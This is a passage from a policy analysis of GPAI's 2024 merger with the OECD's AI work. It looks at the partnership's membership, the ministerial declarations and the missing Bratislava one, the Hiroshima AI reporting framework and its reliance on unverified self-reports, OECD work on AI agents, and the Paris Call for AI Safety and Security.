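Wyckoff's evidence was also thin. He counted 44 countries on six continents, but Africa had only one member. He then added the 53 "Friends of the Hiroshima Process", countries that back the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, and mentioned Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. None of the three is a member of GPAI, and Kenya has since become a founder of WAICO.

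GPAI does better when measured by population, almost entirely because of India, which has slightly more people than all 38 OECD countries together. India's membership therefore matters more to GPAI's claim to be global than adding any number of small countries would.

In its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including GPAI, and found that 118 countries had taken part in none of them. The merger did not reduce that number, because the 16 countries it brought into GPAI had already accepted the OECD AI Principles, another of the seven initiatives.

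Those 118 countries can now take part in global AI governance through the UN. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue open to every UN member. The panel is closer than today's GPAI to the body Canada and France first proposed in 2018, which was modeled on the UN's climate panel. Guey and colleagues class the two UN bodies as open to all and give them the highest score for attention to development.

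This supports the second part of Wyckoff's argument. If every country can be heard at the UN, GPAI does not have to include them all, and a smaller group may agree on practical work sooner. Wyckoff warned that a new body should not aim only for inclusivity, and pointed to GPAI's early growth as proof that inclusivity can come with time. This is a good defence of the merged GPAI only if its members start admitting the poorer countries they promised to seek.

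## Whether the merger made AI policy more coherent and useful

If GPAI can leave universal membership to the UN, it has to justify itself by its work. Supporters of the merger expected that work to improve once governments stopped running two bodies on one subject. GPAI's concept note lists expert groups from both bodies that covered similar subjects. GPAI's group on data governance was similar to the OECD's on AI, data and privacy, and its group on responsible AI was similar to the OECD's on AI risk and accountability.

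Before the merger, GPAI reports had to reach the OECD from outside. The new arrangement is meant to connect shared principles, expert research and government policy. The OECD AI Principles give governments common aims and terms. Experts study questions from a work programme that the Plenary has adopted, and the co-chairs of their groups attend when officials discuss the results. The government members of the expert community often run their own countries' AI strategies, so they can use the findings in that work. The Secretariat can also use them in the OECD's databases and guidance.

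Companies also have a stake in coherent AI policy. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes firms that no longer know which of the many principles, standards and frameworks to follow. It recommends "regulatory interoperability", meaning deliberate overlap between countries' rules. If two governments define an AI system differently, a company may have to assess the same product twice. A shared reporting form also spares it from describing its safety practices separately for each government. CEIMIA, GPAI's Montreal centre, published the report with money from Google's charitable arm. Google would gain from simpler rules, but so would smaller firms that can't afford a lawyer in every market.

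### What ministers asked for

In the Belgrade Declaration of December 2024, five months after the merger, GPAI's ministers committed to more analysis and best practices on employment, data governance and privacy, intellectual property, risk, environmental impacts, sustainable agriculture, biotechnology and gaps in AI access between and within countries. They didn't rank these topics or set deadlines. Members were apparently still working out what the merged body was, since the ministers also confirmed that its name was GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty", and backed Serbia's efforts to build consensus on the new model.

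GPAI's ministers next met in Paris on 9 February 2025, before France's AI summit. France had also invited 20 other countries, according to Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers*. Ministers had promised in Belgrade to meet again in Bratislava. In May 2025 Slovakia told its EU partners that it would host a GPAI summit there on 25 and 26 November, and that ministers would adopt a "Bratislava Declaration" with directions for 2026 (the Council of the European Union's *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (2025)).

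That declaration never appeared. Slovakia held an AI forum in Bratislava on those dates, but Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency, describes a high-level AI summit and two education meetings without mentioning GPAI. The GPAI Council met in New Delhi in February 2026 instead, and the co-chairs issued a summary in their own names. By mid-2026, the list in the OECD's *GPAI Declarations* still ended with Belgrade. The Plenary met in June, but there is no sign of a second ministerial meeting in 2026.

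Nobody has publicly explained the missing declaration. One possible reason is that GPAI needs consensus and its members disagree about AI. Two days after the Paris ministerial, 58 countries, including France, India and China, signed the main summit's statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). Governments have also made political statements elsewhere. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) reports that more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration at the wider New Delhi summit in 2026.

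GPAI can do useful technical work without a declaration. But the concept note made ministers responsible for setting its direction, and since Belgrade they have not agreed on a public text that sets it.

### Who started the work

In their February 2026 statement, GPAI's co-chairs called the integrated partnership a success and credited it with building "important bridges between research and AI policy development". They gave no example of a law or national policy that had changed as a result. The projects they named for the future were:

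- more tracking of national AI policies, and live data on computing capacity and AI investment
- wider use of the Hiroshima reporting framework, a form on which companies describe how they manage AI risks
- further analysis of AI agents
- more open-source tools in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI
- the AI Policy Toolkit
- studies of AI in agriculture and other sectors.

Agriculture was also on the Belgrade list. Employment, biotechnology and environmental impacts were too, but the co-chairs did not name a project on any of them.

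Much of this work would probably exist without the merger, as its origins suggest:

| Work | Who started it | Position at the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima reporting framework | G7, with the OECD | Draft ready for testing |
| AI incidents | OECD | Expert group already at work |
| Data on computing capacity | OECD | Expert group on compute and climate already at work |
| Papers on AI agents | OECD staff, with GPAI's Plenary | Not on the list of expert groups |
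| Safety of generative AI (SAFE) | GPAI | Active as a GPAI project in February 2025 |

The GPAI name can mislead readers about who started a project. The OECD began its work on AI incidents alone. It runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which Slovakia planned to present at the GPAI summit in Bratislava. By 2026 the OECD said it was promoting incident reporting and learning from incidents jointly with GPAI, including in developing economies. The partnership may have given this work a wider audience.

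### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The reporting framework is the most developed of these projects, and the G7 commissioned it. G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and later that year agreed a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In March 2024 G7 ministers committed to monitoring how companies applied the code, with the OECD's help. The OECD began testing a draft reporting form on 9 July, only six days after GPAI's ministers announced the merger, so the merged partnership cannot be credited with designing it. Twenty organisations in ten countries took part in the test, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*.

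GPAI membership helps determine which organisations can report. An organisation is eligible if it is based in an OECD country, a GPAI country or a country that adheres to the OECD Recommendation on AI. So far, India's Infosys is the only organisation from GPAI's eight non-OECD members to have reported.

The first version of the HAIP reporting form had 39 questions, including how an organisation tests for risks, protects its systems, handles incidents, labels AI-generated content and funds safety research. Organisations answered in their own words, in reports of 9 to 60 pages. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They found that filling in the form could help a company clarify responsibilities and notice gaps in its practices.

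The reports were less useful to outsiders. Thirteen described company-wide practices, one focused on particular models, and ten covered both, so readers could not easily compare them. Most did not clearly separate a company's current practices from its plans, and few included figures such as error rates. Brookings, which published the study with the Center for Democracy and Technology, receives money from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three companies have submitted reports, so the study's criticisms are more credible than its praise.

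A more favorable OECD press release, carried in Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), said that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. But the OECD does not verify the companies' reports, so its evidence could show only that they described taking such steps.

Version 2.0, which the OECD (2026) launched on 28 May, fixes some of the problems that Bogen and colleagues identified. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers. Model developers, application developers and companies that only use AI can each focus on the questions relevant to their role. The new form also covers AI agents.

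The Hiroshima reporting framework still relies on trusting organisations to report accurately. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD may remove an organisation whose conduct does not match its report. But the Secretariat checks only that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, so someone else would have to discover the mismatch.

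Participation is growing, though unevenly. The OECD's public list shows 25 reports in 2025 and 35 under version 2.0 by 19 November 2026. Sixteen of the first 25 organisations reported again. Ten of the 19 newcomers are French, probably partly because the launch took place in Paris under France's G7 presidency. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years, and Google appears to have done so too.

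Meta and xAI have never reported. Amazon reported in 2025 and pledged to use the new form, as did the French developer Mistral, but neither had used it by 19 November. No Chinese developer is on the list. A company based in China could not join it because China belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI and has not adhered to the Recommendation.

Bogen and colleagues point out that in January 2026 the rules also shut out organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process. The 13 included Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, the three countries Wyckoff named when he argued that the merged partnership could reach beyond its members.

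### AI agents: a better case for the merger

The work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited human supervision, comes closer to the chain that supporters promised. It began with the paper that the Plenary discussed before the OECD published it in February 2026. The new reporting form, which includes questions about agents, followed in May. In September the OECD published *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), based on interviews with organisations that build or use agents. By the end of November, OECD staff had begun to analyse the answers on the form.

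The first of these analyses, the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, introduced the 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September. The second, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, appeared on 1 December. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Twenty of these reported specific ways of identifying the risks, and 16 explained how they manage agents over a system's lifetime. Only eight described assessing the whole system: the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, and the other systems it connects to.

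That last figure is useful to governments. The harm an agent can do depends heavily on what it can access, so a company that tests only the underlying model may miss the main danger. The sample is small, and the real gap may be wider because organisations that volunteer a report are probably more careful than most.

The OECD would probably have studied agents without the merger, since it already had the staff and an expert network. However, three countries outside the OECD commented on the first paper, and the Plenary gave them a regular place to do so. The merger's clearest contribution here was to let more governments shape a common vocabulary early. The gain is modest, but the old GPAI was not well placed to provide it.

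### What happened to GPAI's own projects

GPAI's practical projects have fared worse than the OECD's analysis. SAFE, its project on the safety of generative AI, was still active in February 2025, when the OECD advertised a related event on AI safety and Slovakia planned to present the project in Bratislava. A year later, the co-chairs did not mention it in their statement. It may have finished or continued under another name, but it was no longer one of the partnership's advertised priorities.

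It is also hard to tell what happened to GPAI's old working groups. The merger was supposed to combine them with the OECD's groups, and the Secretariat was to look for gaps and duplication. At the end of 2026, the OECD's AI website still listed "Data Governance" and "AI, Data & Privacy" as separate subjects, along with GPAI's three other former groups. But a website menu is weak evidence of how experts work, and the old pages may just be leftovers. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* describes a combined community of over 500 experts, in groups that follow the work programme.

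The centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo now do most of the practical work, mainly by testing and piloting projects. The concept note mentioned a proposal for them to lead a "Lab, Incubator, and Academy", but in February 2026 ministers heard instead about pilots, competitions and work with young people. The report by Faveri and colleagues shows that the centres can still produce substantial research, but GPAI did not pay for it.

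Some of the new coherence therefore comes from doing less. The official programme now consists largely of databases, reporting forms and policy papers, which the OECD already knew how to produce. This is an improvement for ministries that need comparable information, but people who valued GPAI for trying out AI tools in hospitals or workplaces have less reason to be pleased.

### Does any of this affect the most advanced AI?

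A sceptic could accept these gains and still doubt that they matter much. GPAI's tools are voluntary, and Meta can ignore the Hiroshima form without penalty. Governments that want new promises from developers also tend to seek them elsewhere. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France and Canada, which first proposed GPAI, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

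The Paris Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, so it does not prove that a different forum would have restrained the leading developers. But six willing countries could act without waiting for the others, whereas a GPAI commitment would have needed the agreement of the EU and 46 countries, including the United States.

Defenders of GPAI reply that such agreements need common terms and evidence, which somebody has to prepare. The OECD has a good record of doing this. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China, endorsed the OECD's new Recommendation on AI, as ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD. Both support the argument for shared definitions, but they predate the merger.

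The evidence since then is weaker. In June 2026 CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 of the Hiroshima form with the EU's AI Act and the related code of practice. Two of its staff report in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* that 80% of the form's questions touch on subjects the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those questions (about 46% of all the questions) align strongly or partly with the rules. A company can therefore save work by reusing much of the evidence it prepares for the EU when it fills in the form, but the comparison does not show that lawmakers have used the form.

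There is still no clear case of a law or agreement borrowing from work GPAI began after the merger. It may be too early to expect one, since the first paper on agents appeared only in February 2026. The Paris Call could provide an early test. To share alerts about serious incidents, its signatories will have to agree on what counts as one, and the OECD's experts were working on incidents before the merger.
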